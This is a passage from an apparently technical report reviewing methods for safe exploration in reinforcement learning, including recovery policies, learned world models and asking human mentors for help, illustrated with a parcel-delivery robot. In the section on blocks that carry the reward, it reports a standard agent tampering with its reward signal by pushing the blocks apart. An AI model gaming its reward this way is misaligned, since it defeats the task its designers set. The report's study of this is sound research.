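The exploring policy learns from each result as if its own proposed action had caused it, even when the recovery policy acted instead. If the exploring policy proposes driving towards a ledge and the recovery policy turns the robot round, the exploring policy learns that its proposal leads the robot back where it came from. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

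The discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ determines how early the warning comes. In one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.8$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}=0.3$. If a crash is certain to happen in five steps, its value is $0.8^5\approx0.33$, which triggers a takeover, but at six steps the value is only 0.26. Suppose the parcel robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, chooses ten actions per second and brakes at 1 m/s². It needs about 1.1 metres to stop, but five steps cover only 0.75 metres, so the recovery policy would take over too late. A higher $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives an earlier warning, but if it is too high, the critic's estimates for safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

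Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations during learning. In six simulated tasks, they report a ratio 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the ratio was three times as high, based on three runs per method. Performance fell sharply without initial training on recorded violations, but much less when the critic and recovery policy received this training and then stopped learning.

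In a task where a robot had to pick out one block without toppling the others, the full dataset had 20,000 transitions, 363 of which involved violations. The method still worked well with 1,000 transitions, half as many as the parcel robot has, though every method also received 1,000 transitions of task demonstrations. But the parcel robot's 20 walks include no falls, so $c_t$ is 0 throughout. A critic that rates every action as perfectly safe would fit that data without error and never trigger a takeover. Thananjeyan and colleagues' programs produced violations deliberately, for example by steering the simulated agent into the nearest obstacle. Someone would have to produce falls in the stairwell the same way, presumably in a simulator.

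### Two ways to fail

A takeover rule can fail to detect a danger, or it can detect the danger but hand control to a recovery policy that can't escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The table gives a range wherever they tested two kinds of recovery policy.

| Task | Violations with the recovery policy in control |
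|---|---|
| Picking out a block | 95–98% |
| Maze, position known | 83–86% |
| Maze, camera images | 58–72% |
| Picking out a block near a moving arm | 27–55% |
| Physical robot, camera images | 0% |

On the physical robot, the critic failed to detect the danger every time. In the first three tasks, it usually gave a warning, but either the warning came too late or the recovery policy couldn't use it, and the count doesn't show which.

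Suppose a dangerous situation arises in a fraction $h$ of episodes, the rule misses it with probability $m$, and the fallback policy fails with probability $f$ after taking over. The robot then falls with probability

$$h\,\big[m+(1-m)f\big].$$

With $h=0.1$, $m=0.02$ and $f=0.05$, this gives about 7 falls per 1,000 episodes. A perfect takeover rule would reduce that only to 5, whereas a perfect fallback policy would reduce it to 2.

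### Keeping enough budget for the fallback policy

SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, bases its takeover rule on the budget $d$ of a constrained Markov decision process. Before each action, it checks whether the robot could take that action, follow the fallback policy for the rest of the episode and still stay within budget.

To answer this, SOOPER predicts how the state changes with an ensemble of neural networks, as SAVED does. Their average prediction, $\mu_n$, serves as the model in episode $n$, and their spread, $\sigma_n$, measures its uncertainty. Ideally, the algorithm would find the highest cost under any plausible model, but that calculation is intractable. Instead, it adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of each predicted step:

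$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\rVert\big)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\Big].$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the fallback policy, which chooses every action after the first, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of pessimism. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\lambda$ and under their assumptions, the penalised cost is at least as high as the worst plausible one. If $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode, the exploring policy may act at step $t$ only if

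$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

Suppose the budget is 5 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 2. The table shows what happens with two possible proposals.

| Proposed action | Cost so far | Pessimistic future cost, discounted | Total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look into the workshop | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | Exploring policy |
| Cross the workshop | 2 | 3.4 | 5.4 | Fallback policy |

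Most of the 3.4 may come from uncertainty. For example, the model might predict a cost of 1 for crossing the workshop, with the uncertainty penalty adding the other 2.4. Data from nearby could halve the penalty, which would bring the total to $2+1+1.2=4.2$ and allow the robot to cross. The set of policies that SOOPER allows therefore grows as the model improves.

### Planning around the takeover

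An exploring policy that keeps triggering takeovers will learn little about better routes. SOOPER therefore trains the exploring policy in the learned model, where each episode ends at takeover with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback policy would collect from there.

Suppose one plan earns a reward of 2 before the takeover and the fallback policy would earn another 3, for a total of 5. Another plan avoids the takeover and earns 6, so the exploring policy learns to prefer it. If every plan that avoided the takeover earned less than 5, triggering the takeover would be the better choice. Training doesn't need a separate safety constraint, because the simulated episode ends before the exploring policy can benefit from an action that the takeover rule would block. The simulated robot can propose dangerous actions without harming anyone.

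The exploring policy also receives a bonus, proportional to $\sigma_n$, for visiting places where the model is uncertain. The bonus leads it to collect data that could make more policies available, even where the predicted reward is low. Some earlier methods first explore without regard to the task and then look for a good policy. SOOPER does both at once, so the robot can make useful deliveries while it learns.

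### The guarantees and a gap in the proof

Wendl and colleagues guarantee that every episode stays within budget. They also guarantee that, with high probability, the total reward lost relative to the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. Their bound on the total loss over $N$ episodes is proportional to $\sqrt N$ times a factor that depends on how hard the environment is to learn.

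The assumptions are demanding:

- Random disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, with known limits on how fast.
- The dynamics are no more complex than a known bound allows, and the set of plausible models contains the true one.
- The fallback policy satisfies the constraint under every model that is plausible at the start. From every state, its true expected future cost is also no higher than that of the best safe policy.

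The safety argument works well when outcomes are predictable. Each test already includes what the fallback policy would add from the next step on, so the robot can always switch to that policy without exceeding the budget. But when outcomes are random, the published proof appears to have a gap. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 5 and an action passes the test with an expected total of 4.9. The action is equally likely to lead to a bad state, where the fallback policy would bring the expected total to 7, or a good state, where it would bring it to 2.8. The fallback policy takes over in the bad state, but in the good state the rule lets the exploring policy raise the expected total to just under 5. The average is then almost 6, which exceeds the budget.

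The proof treats the time of takeover as independent of luck, but takeovers are more likely after bad luck. The uncertainty penalty may be large enough to mask this problem early on, but the penalty shrinks as the model improves. The proof also assumes the fallback policy keeps control until the end of the episode, whereas the printed rule is checked again at each step and could hand control back.

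Discounting also loosens the rule late in an episode. With $\gamma=0.99$, a future cost of 50 counts as only about 2.5 at step 300, so an action that would be far over budget at the start could pass the test. For hazards such as the stairwell, a designer would need a separate limit on the probability of a fall. Wendl and colleagues list high-probability constraints on particular states as future work.

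### Simulated tasks and a race car

In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback policy under altered physics and then let SOOPER learn under the true physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning in all five. In tasks where other methods also stayed within the limit, SOOPER improved on the fallback policy about as much as they did or more. It also learned to swing up a pole from camera images without exceeding the cost limit. The researchers generally estimated rewards and costs by averaging over batches of 128 episodes, so individual episodes could have exceeded the limit even when the average did not.

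Another test used a fallback policy built only from previously collected data, 2 million transitions from a simulated navigation task. That is 1,000 times as many transitions as the parcel robot has. SOOPER again stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the comparison methods.

In a hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and SOOPER then learned on the real car, which received 60 commands per second. Over five random seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback policy's reward while staying within the cost limit throughout. This is good evidence that the method can cope with delays and imprecise control, but weaker evidence about traps, because the researchers could reset the car for another episode. Wendl and colleagues have not yet extended the method to a robot that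 must learn without resets.

### SAILR and a guide trained to explore

SAILR, a 2021 algorithm, also hands control to a backup policy and treats the takeover as the end of an episode during training. According to Wendl and colleagues, who compared it with SOOPER, the main differences are that SAILR's designer must choose the final reward at takeover by hand and that its guarantee covers only the quality of the final policy. That guarantee also depends on takeovers becoming rare, and Wendl and colleagues note that SAILR has no formal conditions that ensure this.

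The fallback policies described so far come from data or training for a particular task. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues instead train a *safe guide*, SaGui, to explore before the task is known. The guide learns in a simulator or laboratory where unsafe actions are acceptable. It earns reward for varied behaviour and for moving far at each step, while keeping its expected cost within a limit.

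A second policy, the student, then learns the real task. While the student is still unreliable, a KL penalty keeps it close to the guide, and the guide's influence fades as the student improves. Yang and colleagues describe two ways to share control. The guide can act less often over time on a fixed schedule, or take over when the student's behaviour is unsafe. They report that the student learned faster than comparison methods without violating the safety constraint in the target task. However, the constraint covers whole episodes, so it can allow a few unsafe actions.

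Yang and colleagues prove that a safe guide remains safe in the real task if the cost limit there is at least as high as in the guide's training task and the guide's observations retain all the information relevant to future cost. An agent that can observe its own position and that of a threat may meet the second condition. The parcel robot doesn't, because it can't observe the unmarked drops.

A guide is the closest of these policies to a cautious exploratory demonstration, because it learns to investigate rather than to complete a delivery. Recordings of first-time visitors might therefore be useful for training one, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

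### When the fallback policy is unsafe too

None of the fallback policies reported here came from a few human demonstrations. García and Fernández used automatic controllers as teachers, although they say a person could also be the teacher. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained recovery policies on scripted violations, Wendl and colleagues relied on simulators or large datasets, and Yang and colleagues trained their guide by trial and error.

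Suppose a designer uses behaviour cloning on the 20 walks to make a fallback policy for the parcel robot. Takeovers will tend to happen off the recorded routes, where the fallback policy has no examples. If it fails once in 1,000 takeovers on the recorded routes but once in four elsewhere, and 80% of takeovers happen elsewhere, it fails in about 20% of takeovers overall. If the designer tested it only on the recorded routes, they would estimate a failure rate of 0.1%.

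SOOPER offers some protection because it predicts what the fallback policy would do after each proposed action. If the model includes a pit in the workshop and the fallback policy would drive into it, the predicted cost should keep the robot out. But Wendl and colleagues' practical version also learns the cost function from data. If the data contain no falls, the learned function may predict no cost for a pit. The uncertainty penalty is then the only protection, and it fails if all the networks make the same confident mistake about the floor.

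García and Fernández's experiments show that a poor starting policy doesn't always prevent learning. When they started the second stage with a helicopter policy that crashed occasionally, the agent still became nearly optimal but crashed more often than when it started with a safe policy. With a policy that crashed in almost every episode, it improved but got stuck at a mediocre level. Such results are useful in a simulator, where the helicopter can be reset after a crash.

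A slow wheeled robot may not need a learned fallback policy, because it can stop and wait for help if it has room to brake and the floor is sound. A hovering helicopter can't do this, and neither can a robot on a plank that is starting to give way. Demonstrations are more valuable in these cases, but they have to start from the kinds of states in which the fallback policy would take over. A person could steer the robot remotely from awkward positions, in a simulator or on a padded test floor, and show how to back away. Twenty such recordings would probably produce a better fallback policy than twenty recordings of uneventful walks to the lift.

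## Exploring inside a model learned from human trajectories

A fallback policy limits the damage when exploration goes wrong, but the robot still explores in the real building. A designer could instead use the recordings to build a simulator and let the robot explore there. The simulator is a *dynamics model*, usually a neural network, that predicts what the robot will observe after each action. SOOPER also plans in a learned model, but keeps exploring with the real robot to improve it. With the methods below, the robot acts in the real world only after it has finished learning.

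### ReQueST step by step

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, combined a learned simulator with human judgement in an algorithm called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). With human demonstrations, it works as follows:

1. People explore the real environment while avoiding its hazards, and a program records what they see and do.
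2. The dynamics model learns from these recordings to predict what follows each action.
3. A program uses the dynamics model to generate imagined episodes, both safe and unsafe.
4. A person watches the episodes and judges them moment by moment. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with the reward model.
6. The agent starts work in the real environment, where it uses model predictive control to choose the plans with the highest predicted reward.

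Most randomly generated episodes would teach the reward model little. In step 3, the program therefore searches for an episode $\tau$ that solves

$$\max_\tau\; J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $J(\tau)$ measures how useful a judgement of the episode would be, $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the dynamics model gives it, and $\lambda$ controls how realistic it has to be. ReQueST uses four versions of $J$.

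| What the program looks for | Purpose | Example for the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted reward | Find errors that the agent would exploit | Circling the lift without delivering anything |
| Lowest predicted reward | Collect more examples of danger | Driving off the loading dock |
| Most disagreement among several reward networks | Settle doubtful cases | Stopping 40 centimetres from the edge |
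| Least similarity to earlier episodes | Cover new situations | Going down to the basement |

In Reddy and colleagues' version, the person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. In one task, these labels gave rewards of 1, 0 and −10. If the reward model assigns a step a 92% chance of being good and an 8% chance of being unsafe, the predicted reward is $0.92-0.8=0.12$, so the agent prefers that step to one that is certainly neutral, and ReQueST has no separate limit on harm to rule it out.

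### Learning about a trap without visiting it

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in a simulated square with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in the corner furthest from the trap. In the test, it started in the opposite corner and had to get round the trap to reach the goal. Two comparison methods could get feedback only on places the agent had visited. Their agents rarely reached the trap during training, so they didn't learn about it and failed 75% of the time in the test. With ReQueST, which could get feedback on any position, the reward model identified every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap.

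This worked because Reddy and colleagues set $\lambda=0$, which let an imagined episode jump straight to any point in the square, and because the user knew where the trap was. A designer could do something similar for the parcel robot by pointing to a spot on a floor plan and asking an employee whether it is safe. Someone who has worked in the building for ten years would judge this much better than a first-time visitor, even though the visitor would give more useful demonstrations.

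These experiments used simulated users instead of people. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics of the square by hand. In a second task, a racing game, they trained the dynamics model on random driving, which is the kind of exploration that demonstrations are meant to replace. They suggested using safe demonstrations instead, but left that to future work.

### Twenty contractors in an arena

Rahtz and colleagues carried out this suggestion, and their study is the most direct test of human exploratory demonstrations in this report. Their simulated arena contained three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. The agent saw only camera images. In the "cliff edge" version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off.

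The instructions told contractors to explore by visiting as many places as possible, looking at things from many angles, and sometimes leaving the apples uncollected. They also told contractors to be as careful as possible about the edge, but listed the edges among the places to visit. The contractors knew what the hazards were and could usually see them, unlike a first-time visitor to a building with unmarked drops.

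| Data | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds each, about 10 million frames | 20 | 160 hours |
| Judgements of 500 imagined clips with random actions | 1 | 8 hours |
| Judgements of 200 imagined clips with the highest or lowest predicted reward | 1 | 2 hours |

A contractor judged each clip by drawing a curve under the video to rate how well the agent was doing at each moment, from −1 to 1. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to −1 as soon as it came too close to the edge. This gave the reward model much more information than three labels. When Rahtz and colleagues tried labels instead, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten.

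| Agent in the cliff-edge arena | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | About 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer during training than with standard reinforcement learning |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 3 | More than 900 during training, even in the best case |
| Random movement | About 1 | In about half of the test episodes |

All the falls counted against ReQueST during training were contractors' falls. Reducing 900 falls by a factor of 3 would leave 300, and reducing them by a factor of 20 would leave 45.

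The comparison also favours ReQueST in two ways. First, the standard agent wasn't designed for safety, and Rahtz and colleagues didn't test any method that was. The standard agent's penalty for a fall only cancelled out the reward for one apple, because larger penalties kept it from learning the task. Second, they chose settings for the reward model by checking how well the resulting agents did in the actual arena, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible in a real-world task. The training total doesn't include any falls from this tuning.

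### Blocks that carry the reward

A second version of the arena tested whether the agent would tamper with its own reward. Two red blocks stood in the arena, and the distance between them determined a standard agent's reward. Touching either block counted as unsafe.

The standard agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and it barely learned to collect apples. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task. That agent's reward came from the contractors' curves, so moving the blocks did not increase it, and the contractors marked clips down whenever the agent came close to a block. The ReQueST agent still touched blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the other version, particularly in the smaller arenas, where the blocks were closer to the apples.

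### Recordings without a single fall

The dynamics model's training data included falls, because the contractors sometimes fell. To check whether training required these falls, Rahtz and colleagues deleted every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new dynamics model on the rest and collected new judgements of clips it generated. The resulting agents were about as safe as before in both versions of the arena.

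This matters for the parcel robot, whose 20 walks include no falls and so couldn't train Recovery RL's safety critic. ReQueST gets its labels from people, who can see that a robot is near an edge before it falls, so the dynamics model only has to show the edge, not predict what a fall looks like.

A task without a visible approach to danger doesn't offer this help. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the cup can go from safe to falling in a moment. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises.

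The falls were also deleted only after the contractors had fallen, and in a real building those falls would have damaged robots or injured people.

### The safety cost of collecting demonstrations

Suppose a person steers the parcel robot remotely and drives it over an edge once in 1,000 walks. Collecting 15,000 recordings would then cost about 15 falls, and collecting 20 would cost 0.02. More generally, if $N$ is the number of recordings, $h$ the chance of a fall in each, $M$ the number of later deliveries and $f$ the trained robot's chance of a fall per delivery, the expected total is

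$$Nh+Mf .$$

If the larger dataset reduced $f$ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the falls it prevented would offset the 15 extra falls after about 1,500 deliveries. This is a reasonable trade if the falls only damage robots. If people walked the building themselves, a fall could kill someone, and few designers would accept that risk, however many deliveries followed.

There are ways to reduce the harm of collecting this data. Rahtz and colleagues didn't try very hard to prevent contractors' mistakes, and they suggest rewarding people for being careful. They also suggest recording work that people do anyway, which adds no new risk. But employees have little reason to explore at work, so these recordings would mostly show people doing tasks they already do well. Reddy and colleagues point out that one dynamics model can serve many tasks, each with its own reward model, which spreads the harm over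 all of them.

### Hazards missing from the model

ReQueST's reward model may fail to recognise danger in an image, or its dynamics model may leave the danger out of the image. Human judgement can correct the reward model directly, but it can't supply the information about the real environment that the dynamics model is missing.

Human judgement can make up for errors in the dynamics model. Suppose the model's training data includes the edge of the loading dock but no falls, and the model predicts that the robot will float out into the air. A person watching this clip still marks it as dangerous, and the reward model learns to keep the robot away from the edge.

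Suppose there is an unmarked pit in a part of the workshop that nobody visited. The dynamics model was trained on plenty of concrete floor, so it probably predicts concrete there too. A person who doesn't know about the pit sees an imagined clip of the robot crossing solid floor and approves. An employee might recognise the spot and object, but only if the clip looks enough like the real workshop.

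Planning makes such errors more dangerous, because the agent picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. Rahtz and colleagues' agent compared 128 plans at a time. If 1% of plans wrongly appear to offer a safe shortcut, the chance that at least one of 128 does so is

$$1-0.99^{128}\approx 72\% ,$$

and the agent is likely to choose it. ReQueST's search for the highest predicted reward shows the person such plans in advance, which helps if the mistake is visible.

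If a clip was too blurry to make out, contractors were told to draw the curve at 0, the same value as for a view of a plain wall. Blurry clips show where the model's predictions are uncertain, and a value of 0 gives the robot no reason to avoid those places. A pessimistic designer would give blurry clips a negative value.

Informed demonstrators cause a more subtle error. In the example of the two identical corridors, employees who know the building always walk down the safe one. A dynamics model trained on their recordings learns that whoever turns left is safe and whoever turns right is safe, since nobody in the data ever reached the trap:

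$$\Pr(\text{trap}\mid \text{left, in the recordings})=0,\qquad \Pr\big(\text{trap}\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{left})\big)=\tfrac12 .$$

The imagined episodes then show the robot walking safely whichever way it turns, so a person reviewing them finds nothing to rate poorly. As with behaviour cloning, the remedy is to record first-time visitors who test the floor.

### Results with less data

Rahtz and colleagues also trained dynamics models on datasets of different sizes, up to 100,000 recordings. The prediction error changed smoothly with the amount of data. However, the recordings came from random actions, and the researchers measured only prediction error, not falls. Even the smallest dataset had about 50 times as many recordings as the parcel robot's 20 walks. With the largest dataset, apples still shimmered in and out of view in the model's predictions, and Rahtz and colleagues suspect that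 the network's design was the main limit.

The reward model needed much less. The number of apples eaten stopped improving after roughly 250 judged clips. A little human effort may therefore be enough to teach an agent what people consider dangerous, but not how its surroundings work.

### Letting a person make the mistakes

The 2026 conference paper *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, presents a successor to ReQueST. They found ReQueST's search for useful episodes slow. One 50-step clip took over three minutes on their computer, so a person had to wait more than two hours for the 45 clips that gave the best result.

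In DROPJ, a person plays the learned simulator like a video game and deliberately visits hazards, which harms no one because the hazards are simulated. Ten imagined episodes of a racing game took about five minutes and led to better driving than ReQueST's clips did with the same kind of labels.

The person then compares pairs of clips and says whether each is safe. If both are, the person says which is better. The reward model learns from a target $\mu$, the probability that the first clip should win. A perfect fit requires the two clips' total predicted rewards to differ by

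$$R_1-R_2=\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} .$$

If the first clip is merely better, DROPJ sets $\mu=0.75$, which gives a reward difference of about 1.1. If the second clip is unsafe, DROPJ sets $\mu=1$. No finite difference fits that target perfectly, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart, which makes safety count for more than speed.

With these targets, the car spent almost no time off the road and scored an average of 2,097. When Kazantzidis and colleagues used $\mu=1$ for both kinds of answer, the car scored 2,423 but was off the road 6.3% of the time. The best version needed 500 comparisons, or about 66 minutes of a person's time.

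Kazantzidis and colleagues report zero unsafe states during training, but that figure covers only the time inside the simulator. They trained the simulator on 600 episodes that they played in the actual game, some with deliberately unsafe driving. They consider unsafe examples necessary and suggest that, for a real vehicle, these could come from past failures or from controlled tests, such as rolling gently into foam barriers. Rahtz and colleagues' results without any falls suggest that at least some tasks don't need unsafe examples.

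### 2,541 hours of Minecraft

Much larger models of this kind, often called *world models*, can now simulate far more complicated surroundings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of contractors playing Minecraft, a video game in which players dig, build and fight monsters in a large open world. By comparison, the parcel robot's 20 walks last just over three minutes at ten steps per second.

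Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video from the players' actions, then to copy the players and predict rewards, and finally to improve by trial and error inside its own predictions. During this last stage, a KL penalty kept the agent close to the copied policy. It never acted in the game while learning. In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that started from a pretrained vision-language model and only copied the players made the pickaxe in 11% and found no diamonds.

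Hafner and colleagues give safety as one reason for learning this way, since a half-trained robot can be dangerous. But their main results cover success rates and speed, not how often the agent died or did damage. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a long task without acting in the real environment, but not that it will behave safely when it does act there.

Two details of the method matter for hazards, however. Hafner and colleagues trained the video predictions on a uniform sample of the recordings and left out the clips they had selected for success, because those would have made the predictions too optimistic. A set of walks in which nobody falls also contains only successes, so training on it could cause the same problem. The model's memory is also only 9.6 seconds long, so a robot with such a model could test a floor, turn away and soon plan as if it had never tested it.

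Dreamer 4 also needed few recordings that included the players' actions. When Hafner and colleagues gave it all the video but only 100 hours of actions, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as it did with all the actions, by two measures of image quality. It also predicted them fairly well in parts of the game for which it had video but no actions, including an underworld full of lava. When it had no video of the underworld either, its predictions there were poor.

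For the parcel robot, this suggests adding ordinary video to the 20 recorded walks. Someone who knows the building could carry a camera along the edge of the loading dock and film the pit from a safe distance, without steering the robot near either. The robot would still need enough recorded actions to learn how its movements change what it sees, and 100 hours is about 1,800 times what it has.

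## Asking the demonstrator for help during exploration

Most of the methods described so far use demonstrations recorded before the robot started work. The people recording them have to guess where the robot will need guidance, and they can't foresee that in its third week it will take a wrong turn and head for the basement, where none of the 20 walks went. Another walk along the main corridor would add almost nothing. A person could prevent a fall by answering one question when the robot reaches the top of the basement stairs, but the robot has to stop and ask at the right moment.

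### Labels for the places the copy reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects more demonstrations where the copy needs them:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and a training program fits a first copy to the recordings.
2. The copy performs the task, and the program records every state it reaches.
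3. The demonstrator gives the action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new copy.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the designer keeps the copy that performs best. In some versions, the demonstrator also controls a random share of the time steps in step 2, and this share shrinks each round.

Ordinary behaviour cloning makes errors rare only in states that the demonstrator visits. DAgger makes them rare in states that the copy visits, which is why it reduces compounding error. Let $e'$ be the probability that the copy disagrees with the demonstrator, averaged over the states the copy itself reaches. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Now suppose the copy controls the first part of a walk and the demonstrator controls the rest. Moving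 the handover one step later matters only if the copy chooses a different action at that step, and then it adds at most $u$. Moving it from the start of the walk to the end takes $T$ such moves, so

$$J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi^\star)+u\,T\,e' .$$

If a person could correct any mistake within about three steps, then $u$ is about 3. With 100 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and $e'=0.001$, the copy's mistakes add at most 0.3 to the total cost. But if one wrong turn can drop the robot down a lift shaft, the demonstrator can't recover from it either, so $u$ is about 100 and the bound is 10, which is no better than the quadratic bound for ordinary copying. DAgger deals well with mistakes that a person could correct, but in a building with traps, the mistakes that nobody can correct matter more.

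Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off the edge. A person supplied the correct steering for about 1,000 game images per lap. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps from the person, because the laps were too similar to show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Those 15 rounds used about 15,000 labelled images, more than seven times as many examples as the parcel robot has.

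In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Policies trained only on the program's own runs got stuck right up against obstacles, a situation missing from those runs. Policies trained with DAgger also got stuck at first, but the program then supplied the right action for those positions, and the policies learned to get free.

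### Handing over before the mistake

The kart learned to stay on the track partly by falling off, and after each fall the game put it back in the middle. A robot learning this way in a real building would get its most useful labels from dangerous mistakes, such as falling down a stairwell. Letting the demonstrator control random steps offers little protection, because the copy still controls many of the steps near an edge.

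Later variants try to hand over control earlier. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, review three of them:

- In a 2017 method by Zhang and Cho, a learned function predicts the copy's error, and the copy asks for help when the prediction exceeds a threshold.
- In a 2019 method by Menda and colleagues, the demonstrator takes over when several copies disagree enough, or when the copy's action is too far from the demonstrator's. The second test uses far more of the demonstrator's time, because it needs their answer even when the copy is right.
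- A 2021 method by Hoque and colleagues has two thresholds. The copy starts asking when the predicted error rises above the higher one and stops only when it falls below the lower one.

Two thresholds suit a person who has other work to do. Suppose the predicted errors over six steps are 0.10, 0.35, 0.25, 0.32, 0.20 and 0.08. If the copy asks for help only when the error is above 0.3, it interrupts the person twice, for one step each time. If it starts asking above 0.3 and continues until the error falls below 0.1, it interrupts once, for four steps. Hoque and colleagues' method needed more answers in total but fewer interruptions.

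A person can also watch the robot and take over without being asked. But Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a person we trust never to stumble into a complicated accident may not recognise its early stages when somebody else is causing it. For example, an employee who walks over a floor hatch every day may see nothing wrong when a 150-kilogram robot rolls towards it.

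The three variants share a limitation with DAgger. According to Cohen and colleagues, all of these experiments took place in environments that restart, so a late handover led at worst to one lost episode.

### Parenting

*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) describes an agent that asks for guidance before it acts in unfamiliar surroundings. If it has already asked $f$ times in similar surroundings, it pauses to ask with probability $p^f$, where $p$ is a constant, so it always asks the first time. With $p=0.5$, it asks half the time after one earlier question and one time in eight after three. With $p=0.99$, it still asks about 90% of the time after ten.

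When the agent pauses, it proposes two different actions and a person, the "parent", picks one. The parent can also answer "either", or "neither" if both are too dangerous, in which case the agent proposes another pair. A neural network learns to predict the parent's choices. The agent doesn't try out actions to see what reward they bring, so its training doesn't encourage it to repeat an action the parent has rejected. In familiar surroundings, the agent occasionally records short clips of its behaviour and later asks the parent to choose between two of them.

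Frye and Feige tested this in a small simulated grid in which the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. The table shows averages over 1,000 trials, up to the point where the agent had learned the best route.

| Method | Deaths | Questions before acting | Questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 2,300 | None | None |
| Judging recorded clips only | 47 | None | 51 |
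| Parenting, $p=0.5$ | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, $p=0.99$ | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The parent answered about 50 questions in both the second and fourth rows, but the agent died about one-eightieth as often when it asked before acting.

The remaining deaths probably occur because the agent decides when to pause based on the number of questions it has asked, regardless of whether its network has learned the answers. With $p=0.5$, the agent may act alone on its second visit to the water's edge, when its network has had little training on the parent's answer from the first visit.

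An agent that only obeys its parent would never find a better route than the parent knows. To avoid this, Frye and Feige show the parent gradually longer clips. The parent may not see the point of an unusual first step shown alone, but can recognise a good outcome when the clip includes the next few steps. In a simulated garden, the parent's own routine watered about 2 plants in ten steps. After 4,000 questions about clips of one to four steps, the agent scored close to a standard reinforcement learner, which watered more than 5.

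The parent in these experiments was a program that always gave the correct answer, and no human took part. Frye and Feige say that future tests should relax this. They also suggest the agent could show the parent a video forecast of each proposed action in more realistic tasks. The forecast would need a model of the building, which carries the same risk of omitting a hazard.

### Why survival chances multiply

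Asking 49 questions is manageable in a small grid, but in a building the robot will keep meeting new situations, so we need to know whether it can eventually ask less often without becoming dangerous. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues study this problem for an agent that makes $T$ decisions in a row. In each situation $x_t$, the agent either chooses an action $y_t$ itself or asks a *mentor*, who shows the action they would take.

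Let $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ be the probability of getting through step $t$ without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of getting through all the steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

This doesn't require the risks at different steps to be independent, because each factor takes the earlier steps into account. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

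Most theory of this kind adds up rewards and requires only that the average shortfall per step approach zero. A robot can meet that standard and still be almost certain to suffer a catastrophe. Suppose its risk of catastrophe per step is 1% over 10,000 steps and 0.1% over a million. The risk per step falls, but the chance of survival is about $2\times10^{-44}$ in the first case and even smaller in the second. The total risk over all $T$ steps has to approach zero, so the risk per step must fall faster than $1/T$.

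### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning that the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. This holds even if the agent knows all the situations in advance and similar situations call for similar actions.

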